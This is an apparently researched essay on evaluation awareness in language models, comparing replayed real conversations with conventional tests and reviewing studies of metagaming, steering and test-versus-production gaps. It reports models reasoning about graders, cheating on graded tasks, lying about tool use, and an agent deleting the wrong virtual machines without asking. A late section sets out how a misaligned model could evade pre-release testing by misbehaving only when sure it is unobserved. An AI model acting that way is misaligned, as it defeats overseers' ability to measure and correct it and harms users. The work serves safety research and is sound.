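| A reward-hacking test with a time limit | 100% | 1.7% | 97.9% |
| "Sabotage safety eval", an alignment test | 100% | 43.7% | 96.5% |

The four tests are equally easy to recognise when judged by detection alone, but GPT-5.2 reasoned about grading or oversight in almost every run of two of them and in none of the 299 runs of the long-document test.

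### GPT-5.2 and its own conversations

Williams and colleagues used the same measures to compare replays with real conversations. GPT-5.2 wrote the replies in all three groups of transcripts: its real ChatGPT traffic, replays of that traffic, and conventional tests. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 served as the detectors and monitors. Each detector received the whole transcript, with no memory of writing it.

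The researchers used a mix of public and private tests, with questions and agent tasks, covering alignment and ability. They didn't want the result to depend on GPT-5.2 having seen a particular test before, or on its use of tools.

| Source of transcripts | Labelled a test by the detector | Spoken awareness | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
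| Alignment tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Alignment tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME, a mathematics competition | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA, private questions | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench, private coding tasks | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

(Scheming here means pursuing a hidden aim against the developer's wishes.)

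The detector flagged slightly fewer replays than real conversations. It should have flagged more if GPT-5.2 could tell that a replay was artificial. On all three measures, the replay rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real traffic, while the rates in the alignment tests differed from those in real traffic by factors of about 18 to 1,500.

Still, these results are another sign that the replay software didn't reproduce the real product exactly. The percentages for spoken awareness correspond to about 54 of 299,000 real replies and 21 of 300,000 replayed ones, a difference of a factor of 2.6. By the noise formula that OpenAI later used for GPT-5.6 Sol, chance would usually explain a factor of only up to about 1.5 with counts like these. The gap in metagaming, a factor of 1.6, is also too large to plausibly be noise. Something in the replay apparently made GPT-5.2 write less about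 tests and oversight than it did with real users, which is less worrying than if it had written more.

The highest figure for spoken awareness, 26.8%, comes almost entirely from one test, "Sabotage safety eval", which supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 scheming transcripts. In the other 14 scheming tests combined, GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested in about 1.8% of transcripts and metagamed in about 11%. Those rates are still about 100 times as high as in real traffic, so the main comparison holds, but the pooled figures greatly overstate the rates in a typical scheming test.

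### What gave the tests away

The detector relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions, which a developer could remove without changing what a test measures. But a detector can succeed on obvious clues without using subtle ones, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-5.2 would still recognise the tests without the obvious ones.

Similar clues appear in real traffic. According to Williams and colleagues, most of the detector's false alarms there involved people trying out what the model could do or asking for help with schoolwork. If a pupil pastes in an exam question, a replay of the conversation will contain it too. A replay should reproduce these false alarms, since the aim is to forecast how the model will behave with its actual users.

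Removing personal details could make the replayed conversations look artificial. The detector comparison would miss this, because OpenAI removed the details from the real transcripts too, leaving the same kinds of gaps in both groups. Spoken awareness and metagaming are better evidence here, because GPT-5.2 wrote its original reasoning when the details were still in place. Neither measure was higher in the replays.

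### When another model wrote the earlier replies

The experiment replayed GPT-5.2's own traffic, so any earlier replies in a conversation were its own. In a real forecast, those replies come from the candidate model's predecessor but are presented as the candidate's. An unfamiliar style, or a mistake the candidate wouldn't have made, might lead it to take the conversation for a test. The experiment doesn't test whether this happens, although every forecast made before a release depends on the answer.

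The forecasts for GPT-5.4 provide some evidence. The model voiced suspicion that it was being tested at a rate of 2.7 per 100,000 when it continued GPT-5.2's conversations and 2.2 per 100,000 in real use. If GPT-5.2's replies had often made it suspicious, and if it had written this down, the rate in the continued conversations should have been much higher than in real use.

However, these figures are based on only about five flagged replies in the replay and 15 in real traffic. With so few, chance alone could produce a gap of up to 2.3×, so the older replies could have doubled GPT-5.4's spoken awareness without the increase showing up in the comparison. The comparison does make a tenfold increase very unlikely.

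These rates are also not directly comparable with those from the GPT-5.2 experiment. The forecasting study reports 10.3 cases of spoken awareness per 100,000 in GPT-5.2's real traffic, while the experiment reports 18 per 100,000 (0.018%). The two used different samples and different labelling models.

OpenAI could test the problem more directly by giving GPT-5.4 two sets of transcripts, one from its own real traffic and one in which it continues GPT-5.2's conversations, and prompting it to label each transcript as a test or real use. OpenAI could also prompt it to say whether it wrote all the earlier replies. Prefixes with only one user message would serve as a control, since they contain no earlier replies.

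### Suspicious tasks and suspicious surroundings

Comparing conventional tests with real traffic doesn't separate two possible reasons a model might suspect it is being tested. An alignment test's messages and tools may be unconvincing. The test may also involve a situation that rarely occurs in ordinary use, such as a chance to deceive a safety board, which might make the model suspicious however convincing the details are.

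Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. Their team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, studied whether models would sabotage safety research if they worked as assistants inside an AI company. They used Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model tests another by playing the user and making up the results of the other's tool calls.

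Petri's standard version often produced unrealistic scenes, with suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake results. The team therefore imitated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by inspecting the requests it sends and copying its tools and its way of managing long sessions. It then compared three kinds of session:

- real sessions in which the institute's own staff used Claude Code
- simulated sessions with ordinary tasks, which a language model had summarised from the real sessions
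- simulated sessions with an opportunity to sabotage safety research

The real sessions and the simulated ordinary ones involve similar tasks, so a model that can tell them apart must be recognising the surroundings. The researchers showed models one session of each kind and asked which was more likely to be a test. A preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 did best, choosing correctly 62% of the time. Most of the models scored below 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

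The models could still pick out the sabotage tests, although these used the same simulated environment. When explaining their judgments, they often mentioned the sensitive situation and high stakes. Better simulation couldn't make the task itself ordinary, but it had helped somewhat. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the improved version less test-like than standard Petri in 74% of comparisons.

Souly and colleagues point out that if a test contains the same mix of tasks as real use, any suspicion the tasks arouse will also occur in real use, so the test can still represent real behaviour. Replayed real conversations meet that condition as long as people keep asking for similar things, but a sabotage test can't, because hardly anyone currently gives a model such tasks.

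The evidence comes from coding sessions at one institute, and the researchers didn't replay conversation prefixes. Sonnet 4.5 produced all the real sessions, while each model judged simulated sessions it had produced itself. For the other Claude models, the real and simulated sessions therefore came from different models as well as different settings. That should have made them easier to tell apart, which makes the poor results somewhat more convincing.

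The study also measured how often models brought up testing without being asked. Across the study's tests, Opus 4.5 Preview mentioned the possibility of being tested in 17.1% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 12.7% when it didn't. For Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 36.3% and 26.5%. These figures include passing and hypothetical mentions, and the models often went on to treat the situation as real.

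Counting such mentions is harder in Petri than in a replay, which has only one new reply. In Petri, when the tested model shows suspicion, the model running the test can go back to an earlier point and try a different approach. One test can then have several branches, some with suspicion and some without. Souly and colleagues reported separate figures for the last branch, any branch and the average over branches.

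### How metagaming grew in training

Training may, as a side effect, make models more likely to reason about being tested. OpenAI examined versions of o3, one of its earlier reasoning models, saved during a stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities. This stage came before any safety training and included no alignment tasks, but the rate at which the model's output mentioned that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% in alignment tests.

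In tests of ability, stated awareness of being in an alignment test stayed at zero throughout, but metagaming increased in both ability and alignment tests. In one coding scenario with an impossible task, for example, o3 considered which hidden tests might run after it submitted its answer and whether they would detect its workaround.

OpenAI found that longer chains of thought, which would give o3 more room to mention graders, couldn't account for the whole increase in metagaming. In a test that gives a model a reason to falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed roughly the same length.

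How often a model reasons about being tested also depends partly on whether such reasoning seems useful. In another test, OpenAI told o3 that it was being evaluated and that a score above a certain threshold would prevent its release. o3 reasoned about the evaluation more and more over the course of training. When OpenAI reversed the rule so that a score below the threshold would prevent release, this reasoning didn't increase. Both versions told the model it was being evaluated, so realism can't explain the difference.

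OpenAI suggests that training may select for metagaming because thinking about how an answer will be graded often helps a model get a better grade. It has also seen metagaming increase in more recent training runs. If this explanation is right, developers can't expect the problem to disappear as models improve, and more realistic tests would address only part of it.

Metagaming also occurs with real users, though rarely, so a realistic replay should contain a little of it. In samples of traffic, human reviewers at OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.03% of ChatGPT replies and 0.01% of employees' Codex conversations. The rate for GPT-5.2's ChatGPT traffic was higher, at 0.12%, but OpenAI warns against comparing rates between models, and that figure may include false alarms of the kind that reviewers removed from the other two.

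### Silence proves little

In replayed conversations, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rarely mentioned being tested, but they may have noticed without saying so.

In the long-document test, GPT-5.2 identified every transcript as a test when asked, but never mentioned testing while doing the work. It may never have considered whether it was being tested, or it may have recognised the test at once and had no reason to comment, and its chain of thought would look the same in both cases.

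Between the end of the training stage described above and o3's release, metagaming in the log test fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and the misbehaviour the test measures almost disappeared. OpenAI says the model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or may have learned not to write down its thoughts about graders, and the company is still working on ways to tell which. Over the same period, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% in the impossible coding task, and it rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in the test where a high score would prevent release.

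Monitors can also miss references to evaluation that a model does write down. As training went on, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be judging it. OpenAI's researchers had to do extensive manual reading to work out what these words meant. A monitor that looks for "test" and "evaluation" might miss all of them.

Souly and colleagues recorded no unprompted mentions of testing by GPT-5, but they couldn't see its chain of thought, and it wrote little other text while using tools. They warn that they had less insight into GPT-5's awareness of testing than into the Claude models'. The lack of recorded mentions therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 was the least suspicious of the four models.

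Asking a model directly to tell replays from real conversations is a useful complement here because the result doesn't depend on what the model writes while working. If it can't tell them apart, it probably isn't silently treating them differently, provided it tries to answer correctly. The near-equal detection rates of 5.12% and 5.38% are therefore the strongest evidence in the GPT-5.2 experiment, but more capable models may recognise clues that GPT-5.2 missed.

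### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

Results for newer models are less reassuring, at least for agents. When OpenAI replayed its employees' Codex tasks for the GPT-6 Astra card, Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 9.6% of its replays and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%. The rate in the original work was 0.76%.

Astra's rate was almost 13 times the original traffic's 0.76%, whereas the replayed and original rates for GPT-5.2's chats differed by a factor of less than 3. The replayed tools may be part of the reason, since a language model invented many of their responses. But OpenAI doesn't consider 0.76% a good baseline, because several different models had done the original work. The results for Sol and Astra support this objection, since one mentioned testing more than three times as often as the other on the same tasks with the same kind of simulated tools. Astra might likewise mention testing more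 often than older models do in real work.

OpenAI puts more weight on a direct comparison. It showed GPT-5.6 Sol the replayed and original versions of a task, and Sol mistook Astra's replay for the original 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. This shows that the replays were fairly convincing to Sol, but not how convincing they were to Astra, the more capable model and the one whose behaviour OpenAI wanted to forecast.

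OpenAI reports almost identical rates of metagaming in real and replayed Codex work and says this adds to its confidence in the method. Because OpenAI counts awareness of an alignment test as a form of metagaming, this result is hard to reconcile with the large gap in how often models voiced that awareness. Other kinds of metagaming may have been common enough to hide the gap, or the two monitors may have had different criteria.

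OpenAI could settle much of this by repeating the GPT-5.2 experiment with Astra, replaying Astra's own Codex sessions and comparing the replays with the originals. Because the model would be the same in both, any large difference would have to come from the replay.

Astra also mentioned testing very often in made-up scenarios. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined a near-final version in six environments. At the second-highest reasoning setting, Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples and GPT-5.5 in 27.7%. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. The rate in the Codex replays was less than a quarter of that, even with their invented tool responses.

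In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. But the institute notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated. A model that writes "this is a test" may be responding to a clue, or it may have picked up the habit in training and write the same thing to real users.

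Low rates of models saying they suspect a test will also become harder to interpret if models write down less of their reasoning. OpenAI found that telling Astra about a monitor could lead it to shorten its chain of thought disproportionately. Astra can also do far more than earlier models without writing any reasoning.

The trend seems to have continued with GPT-6.2 Astra. It showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's system card as quoted in the newsletter thezvi. The newsletter concludes that, unless OpenAI changes course, we can safely assume future Astra models will always know when they are being tested. That conclusion goes well beyond the quoted sentence, which gives no rate and doesn't distinguish made-up tests from replays of real conversations.

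## Whether recognising a test changes behaviour, and in which direction

Developers usually worry that a model will behave better when it thinks it is being tested, which would make tests understate its misbehaviour. According to OpenAI, this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests on its own o3 and on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. But experiments on other models have found weaker effects, and some have found that models behave worse when they recognise a test.

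### Changing what a model believes

The easiest check is to compare runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. *SayDo* (2026) did this for language models controlling simulated robots. On hazardous tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs where its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of the others. Two other models also acted unsafely less often when their reasoning mentioned a possible test.

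A comparison like this can't establish that suspicion causes refusal, because a blatantly dangerous task is more likely to make a model suspicious and probably also more likely to make it refuse. The researchers saw no systematic effect of awareness on the outcome. In one run, the model wrote that it was in a simulated test and that the correct response might be to refuse. It then decided that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and carried out the pour.

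To test whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to change the model's awareness and keep the task the same. Schoen and colleagues (2025) did this with o3 by editing its chain of thought, inserting reasoning about being tested in some runs and removing it in others. According to the summary in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the model took fewer covert actions (things it hides from the people it works for) when it believed it was in a test, as expected.

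According to Longterm Wiki, training o3 not to scheme reduced its scheming but raised its awareness of being tested from 2.3% to 4.5%. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from o3 recognising more of the tests. Stated awareness can't explain much of it, though, because if o3 mentioned a test in 4.5% of runs, good behaviour in those runs could lower the failure rate by at most 4.5 percentage points.

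### Steering Claude

Editing the chain of thought changes only what the model has written. Steering strengthens or weakens chosen patterns in the model's internal activity while it writes. Anthropic used it on Sonnet 4.5, where it had found patterns that responded to things such as "fake or suspicious content" and had grown stronger during training. The wiki reports that suppressing these patterns lowered spoken awareness of being tested from 80% to between 0% and 40%, and that misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%.

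The steered model therefore misbehaved up to 9% of the time, a failure rate that was not visible in the perfect score. Part of the rise may have another cause. A model that is worse at detecting suspicious content may misbehave more often when given a suspicious request, even if it never considers whether it is being tested.

By contrast, steering had little effect on Claude Opus 4.5's misbehaviour, though it again made the model mention tests less often, according to *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*, an online commentary on Anthropic's system card. Anthropic also steered the model in tests where it hadn't mentioned being tested, in case it had noticed without saying so.

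Anthropic trained the two models differently. It trained Sonnet 4.5 on prompts resembling honeypots, which are situations that deliberately offer a chance to do something seriously wrong. For Opus 4.5, it replaced these prompts with things like chats in which a user's problem has a convenient but unethical solution. The commentary offers a low-confidence guess that Opus 4.5 relied less on the thought of being tested as a reminder to do the right thing.

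That would explain why steering had so little effect, but the steering may also have been too weak. Anthropic applied it at only one point in the model, and the model still sometimes said it was being tested. The author would have liked to see such statements eliminated. A commenter replied that eliminating them might also suppress other traits, such as a willingness to say controversial things, while leaving unspoken awareness in place.

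Opus 4.5 still mentioned being tested about as often as Sonnet 4.5 did. Two models can therefore mention tests equally often even though suspecting a test changes the behaviour of only one of them, so a developer can't tell from the frequency of these mentions alone whether suspicion affects a model's behaviour.

Testers can't correct a model's score for its awareness of being tested unless they know how that awareness affects its behaviour. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo Research cited an early version of Claude Opus 4.6's strong awareness of being tested as a reason it couldn't properly assess the model's alignment.

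### Mixed results in other models

*A Model Organism* also covers experiments on a wider range of models. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) steered several models' awareness of tests and found that the effect on behaviour varied in size and direction between models. Knecht and colleagues (2026) inserted or removed explicit statements of test awareness in open-weight reasoning models, which had at most a small effect on the answers.

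A small effect of this kind doesn't rule out a larger effect of unspoken awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models to separate test prompts from real-use prompts. At the best point in each model, the classifier ranked a random test prompt as more test-like than a random real-use prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All six models therefore carry some information about the difference, but the classifier can't show whether that information affects their behaviour.

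According to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

Signs of a test can also make a model behave worse. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude, nicknamed Hacker Opus, on the worst training tasks they could find, including many that were faulty or impossible and so rewarded cheating. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how the model cheated on graded tasks. When an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot, it refused, just as regular Opus did. But Anthropic could get it to help by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

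A recognisable test would badly overstate how often Hacker Opus helps ordinary users with terrorism. A replay of ordinary chats would probably give a better estimate but miss most of the cheating, because few people give a chatbot a task with a visible grader. Anthropic built this model to be extreme, so its behaviour is evidence that the effect can occur, but not that it is common in released models.

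### Respecting warnings in tests and at work

The most direct comparison between a test and real use comes from OpenAI. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examines how agents on long tasks respond to warnings, restrictions and other obstacles. It compares six models' success in a test with their success in similar situations in production. According to the news site Infobae, the test is called "respecting warnings" and the real cases came from anonymised Codex records.

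All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae. They also voiced awareness of being tested more often in the test (57.0% to 83.7% of cases) than in real use (4.6% to 23.5%). If awareness had simply made them behave better, they should have done better in the test.

Hsu and Arnesen suggest that a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks the test is for. The press report gives these success rates:

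| Attempts in the test | Success |
|---|---|
| Model inferred that the test was about respecting warnings | 61.3% |
| Model inferred that it was about resisting malicious instructions | 22.8% |
| All attempts | 46.1% |

An agent that is trying to pass a test could fail because it guesses wrongly what is being tested. In an invented example, an agent told to free up disk space finds a note in one folder asking people not to delete the contents because another team still needs them. If the agent thinks the test is about warnings, it leaves the folder alone. If it thinks the test is about prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in files for an agent to read, it may take the note for a trap and delete the folder.

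Unrealistic scenarios could make such guesses more common. The online essay *Deployment Awareness* gives the example of an expert asked for advice on a made-up political crisis in which the trade figures don't add up. The expert may be unable to give a sensible answer because no real situation matches the description. A capable model in a badly made test might likewise have to guess what the tester had in mind. Its answer would then reveal little about how it behaves in real situations, even if the model is well-intentioned.

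### What the intervention can explain

The success rates alone don't prove that the guess caused the behaviour, since a more careful model might be better both at guessing the aim and at respecting warnings. Hsu and Arnesen therefore varied what they told the models about the test. Saying only that the agent was being tested produced no significant change. Naming the correct aim and naming an incorrect one shifted success substantially in opposite directions.

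The models already mentioned a test in more than half of the attempts, so the simple statement often gave them no new information. This makes the lack of change after it weaker evidence that awareness doesn't matter. To find out whether it does, the researchers would also have to reduce awareness, as Anthropic did by steering Claude.

Telling a model that a test checks whether it respects warnings is also close to instructing it to respect them. The intervention shows that telling a model the aim can change its behaviour, but an aim the model guesses for itself may have a weaker effect. Still, the attempts in which models worked out the aim themselves follow the same pattern, and the gap between test and real use was largest for the models that most often named a wrong aim.

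It is unclear how much of the gap comes from wrong guesses. According to Infobae, the researchers cautioned that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately and that six models are too few for firm conclusions. If the warnings in Codex are easier to judge than those in the test, models will do better in Codex even if they make no guess about whether they are being tested.

The researchers could tell these explanations apart by replaying the real Codex cases with an added sentence that names a right or wrong aim, which would keep the difficulty the same. They could also rewrite some of the test cases to look like ordinary work and see whether the gap shrinks.

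The real cases also prompted some spoken awareness of being tested. Even the lowest rate, 4.6%, is about six times the 0.76% that OpenAI reported for Codex work in the GPT-6 Astra card. One likely reason is that Hsu and Arnesen studied decisions involving warnings and restrictions, which resemble alignment tests more than routine coding does. The two studies may also have counted awareness differently.

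### A good ranking with the wrong rates

OpenAI says that in Hsu and Arnesen's study, models that did better in the test also tended to do better in production, so the company considers the test useful for comparing models.

The test is much less useful for estimating how often a model fails. A model with the overall success rate of 46.1% fails in 53.9% of test cases. If the gap between its test and real results were the smallest in the study, 10.2 points, it would fail in 43.7% of real cases, and the test would overstate failures by a factor of 1.2. If the gap were the largest, 37.4 points, it would fail in only 16.5% of real cases, and the test would overstate failures by a factor of 3.3. A developer can't correct for this by adding a fixed number of points to every score, because the gap differs so much between models.

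Large differences in the gap can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one model succeeds in 50% of test cases and has the smallest gap, and another succeeds in 40% and has the largest. In use, the first would succeed 60.2% of the time and the second 77.4%. OpenAI's result suggests that such reversals were not typical among its six models, but they could still mislead a developer comparing two models with similar scores.

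Hsu and Arnesen say they are starting to track the gap directly. That should help with the next model only if it misreads tests about as often as current models do.

### How much suspicion could distort a replay

Deployment simulation depends less on correcting for test awareness, because the model voices suspicion about as rarely in replayed chats as in real ones. It does so more often in agent replays. OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in the simulated tool responses can reveal that the environment is artificial and affect the model's behaviour.

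The possible error in the forecast depends on whether recognising a test makes the model behave better or worse. Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 9.6% of its Codex replays. Suppose that misbehaviour is equally likely in all the tasks, that Astra behaves perfectly when it suspects a test, and that it is never suspicious in real use. If the true rate of some misbehaviour is 200 per 100,000, the replays would give about 181, which is still a very good forecast.

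If a model behaves worse when it suspects a test, a replay can make a rare problem look several times as common as it is. Suppose the true rate is 20 bad replies per 100,000, but the model suspects a test in 9.6% of replayed replies, and 1% of those are bad. Those replies would contribute 96 bad replies per 100,000 and the rest about 18, for a total of 114, nearly six times the true rate.

A model won't suspect a test equally often in all conversations, because requests that look like a test of its ethics are often the ones where it could do something wrong. GPT-5.2 voiced awareness of being tested in about 7 of every 100,000 replayed chats. That is negligible beside the 256 in which it misrepresented its work, but it gave unsafe replies about self-harm in only 5.1 per 100,000. If the chats where it voiced awareness were mostly about self-harm, they could completely distort the forecast of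 those unsafe replies.

These calculations include only the suspicion that a model writes down. To look for unwritten suspicion, a developer could use steering, as Anthropic did in its experiments, to make the candidate model less likely to recognise tests, then replay the same prefixes and see whether the rates change. If they barely change, suspicion is probably not distorting the forecast much, provided that the steering worked and had little other effect.

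### A model that waits until it is sure

*Deployment Awareness* argues that a model trying to hide misconduct only needs to recognise occasionally that a situation is real, even if it never recognises a test.

Suppose a misaligned model behaves well whenever it recognises a test and misbehaves otherwise. If it recognises 99% of 1,000 tests, it will still misbehave in about ten, and a single clear failure might be enough to stop the release.

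A more cautious model behaves well by default and misbehaves only when it is sure that it is in real use. It passes every test that doesn't convince it the situation is real, including tests it doesn't recognise as tests. If it is sure in only 1% of conversations after release, it can misbehave in those and behave well in the rest.

This strategy requires the model to understand that it will be tested before release and may not recognise every test. It may not have to reason this out. According to the essay, training that penalises visible misconduct could favour models that are cautious when in doubt, much as weeds can evolve to resemble crops.

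This argument describes what a model could do and doesn't show that any current model does it. There is some evidence for one part of the argument, that models may use knowledge of tests they picked up in training. *A Model Organism* reports that Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) found such knowledge may make models behave more safely even when the models never mention being tested.

The essay also describes a strategy for a model that can't tell tests from real use at all. It misbehaves at random in one of every 10,000 interactions. The chance that it gets through 1,000 tests without misbehaving is

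(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 90%

At two million interactions a day, it would then misbehave about 200 times a day.

A large replay makes this strategy much harder. In 200,000 replayed conversations, the model would misbehave about 20 times, with about a two-in-a-billion chance of never misbehaving. To have a 90% chance of getting through the replay without misbehaving, it would have to misbehave only once in two million interactions, or about once a day after release.

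But a model can misbehave deliberately and still be released if the misconduct looks like an ordinary fault. OpenAI's graders flagged GPT-5.4 for lying about tools in about 200 of every 100,000 replies, and OpenAI released it. If a model deliberately told ten more such lies per 100,000 replies, the forecast would hardly change. The essay assumes that developers discard a model once they catch it misbehaving, which is reasonable for an attempt to sabotage security software but not for every false statement in a chat.

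### What replayed conversations could reveal

Replays have an advantage over made-up tests when a model misbehaves only if it is certain that a conversation is real. Specific details that would be hard to invent might convince it, and a replay contains many of them. If those details lead the model to misbehave with a user, they may also lead it to misbehave in the replay.

In the essay's notation, a scenario *S* gives the model an observation, Observe(*S*), and its policy π chooses an action from that observation alone. If a replayed conversation *R* and a live conversation *L* look identical to the model, then

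π(Observe(*R*)) = π(Observe(*L*))

Even a deceptive model can't follow one policy in the replay and another in the live conversation. Its replies may differ by chance, but the probability of misconduct must be the same.

The model may detect clues that occur only in live conversations. OpenAI removes personal details before a replay, so an intact name and address would suggest a real user. A web search that returns news about the model's own launch would be good evidence that the model is in use. An attached file would be another clue, since Williams and colleagues left conversations with attachments out of the replays.

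None of these clues is conclusive, because developers can invent names, files and news stories for tests and could also use invented details to fill gaps in old conversations. A model that had learned that developers do this would have less reason to rely on the clues.

Existing measurements don't show how much of a problem this is. GPT-5.2 labelled replayed and real conversations as tests at almost the same rate, but these rates are averages over hundreds of thousands of conversations. They could be this close even if the model were completely sure that a few of the real conversations were not tests.

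A developer could look for those few by mixing equal numbers of live and replayed conversations and asking the model how sure it is that each one is live. If the replays are convincing, they should make up about half of the 1% of conversations that the model is most sure are live. If that 1% is almost entirely live, the model has found clues that the replays lack, and the developer could study the conversations to identify them. However, a model that is concealing its strategy might not answer honestly.

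The check after release could also catch a model that had waited until then to misbehave. If the model was sure in 1% of live replies that it wasn't being tested, and misbehaved in a tenth of those, the rate of misconduct would be 100 per 100,000 replies, compared with a forecast near zero. OpenAI's graders should notice such a jump if they recognise the misconduct, but users would already have received the replies. According to the essay, a strategic model would care less about whether it is in a test than about whether an action could backfire. If it knew that OpenAI grades a sample of real conversations, it might stay cautious in those too and misbehave only in traffic it believed nobody was checking.

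Most ordinary conversations would also give a misaligned model little reason to take a risk. The essay contrasts giving film advice with working as an assistant in the Pentagon, where such a model would have far more to gain. The model could therefore give honest film advice in every replayed conversation and still be dangerous in the Pentagon.

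## Agents that use tools

OpenAI can replay a chat conversation by generating a single reply. An agent's turn is much longer and can include hundreds of tool calls, which are commands the model sends to other software to read a file, run a program or contact an online service. The response to each call affects what the agent does next, and many calls change something outside the conversation.

Suppose an engineer asked the coding agent Codex in March to find out why a nightly test of her program kept failing. By April, she has fixed the program, colleagues have edited the same files, and the server has deleted the log. A candidate model given her request now would look for a fault that no longer exists. To recreate the situation in March, OpenAI would need a copy of every system the agent might contact, which Williams and colleagues say may be infeasible.

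Letting the candidate work on live systems would be dangerous because it could cause the harm that OpenAI is trying to forecast. OpenAI describes a case of internal use in which a user allowed GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers that exist only as software). The model couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost. A replay with live access could do similar damage to people who didn't know a test was under way.

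### A language model in place of the tools

Williams and colleagues avoid both problems by using a second language model, the tool simulator, to write each tool's response. They took the idea from *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*, which Ruan, Dong and colleagues published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. No real tool runs in an emulated sandbox, so an agent can do something dangerous without affecting a real system, and the developer doesn't have to build a working copy of each tool. But a language model given only the conversation and the latest command must guess what is in a particular company's files.

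To reduce the guesswork, Williams and colleagues gave their simulator four aids:

- The original session. If the candidate repeats a command that the earlier model used, the simulator can return the same response, and it can adapt that response for a similar command. It can also reproduce failures, such as a service that was briefly unavailable. This is important because unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave.
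- The code as it stood at the time, in a container, which is an isolated environment for running programs. The simulator can run a command there and return the actual result, as long as the command needs nothing from outside.
- A searchable database of tool calls and responses from other sessions, which shows what a tool's responses usually look like.
- Read-only access to network services, so that the simulator can look things up without changing them.

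The original session becomes less useful as the candidate departs from what the earlier model did.

### One command, step by step

In the engineer's original session, GPT-5.4 requested the last 200 lines of Tuesday's log from the test server. The first request timed out and the second worked.

In the replay, GPT-5.5 tries to read the last 50 lines of the same log, but the container can't supply them because the log was on another machine. The simulator finds GPT-5.4's request in the original session and the 200 lines that came back. It can then build its response almost entirely from real data, returning a timeout first, as happened in March, and the last 50 of those lines when GPT-5.5 tries again.

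If GPT-5.5 tries to read Monday's log instead, the original session doesn't contain that log. The simulator can search the database for other logs from this server to learn the format, and use its read-only access to check whether Monday's log still exists. If the log is gone, the simulator has to invent one that is consistent with everything already in GPT-5.5's context, including the test names and program version.

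Suppose that GPT-5.5 tells the server to delete its saved results. The simulator reports that the files are gone, although nothing has been deleted, and a monitor can count the deletion as misbehaviour if the engineer hadn't allowed it. For the rest of the session, the simulator must respond as though the files were missing. If GPT-5.5 lists the folder and still sees them, it has a reason to doubt that the server is real.

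Small mistakes accumulate over a long task. If one simulated response in 100 contained a noticeable inconsistency, and these mistakes were independent, a session with 100 simulated responses would contain at least one with probability

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

### Can another model pick the real session?

Williams and colleagues tested the simulator on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees, drawn at random from those for which they had the complete code. The results may therefore not apply to work that depends on files they couldn't recover. GPT-5.4 had done the original work. In the test, GPT-5.5 redid the last turn while GPT-5.4 simulated the tools.

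A discriminator, also based on GPT-5.4, then received the beginning of a session and two versions of the last turn, one real and one simulated, in random order. It had to pick the real one. When the simulator had none of the aids, the discriminator wrongly picked the simulated version in 11.6% of pairs. With all four aids, it did so in 49.5%, where random guessing would give 50%. Each aid the team tested helped on its own, and the benefits seemed to add up.

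One way to interpret these percentages is to imagine that the discriminator recognises the real version in a share *s* of the pairs and guesses in the rest. It then picks the simulated version in (1 − *s*) / 2 of all pairs, so

*s* = 1 − 2 × (share of pairs in which it picks the simulated version)

OpenAI has also published results of this test in its system cards:

| Model replayed | Aids | Discriminator | Simulated version picked | Implied recognition, *s* |
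|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (Williams and colleagues) | None | GPT-5.4 | 11.6% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5 (Williams and colleagues) | All four | GPT-5.4 | 49.5% | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 (system card) | Original session and code | GPT-5.4 | 47.5% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (system card) | All four | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% | 16% |

The replay in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card came close to 50% with only the original session and the code, so those two aids may provide most of the benefit. However, the simulator's instructions could also have changed between the two tests.

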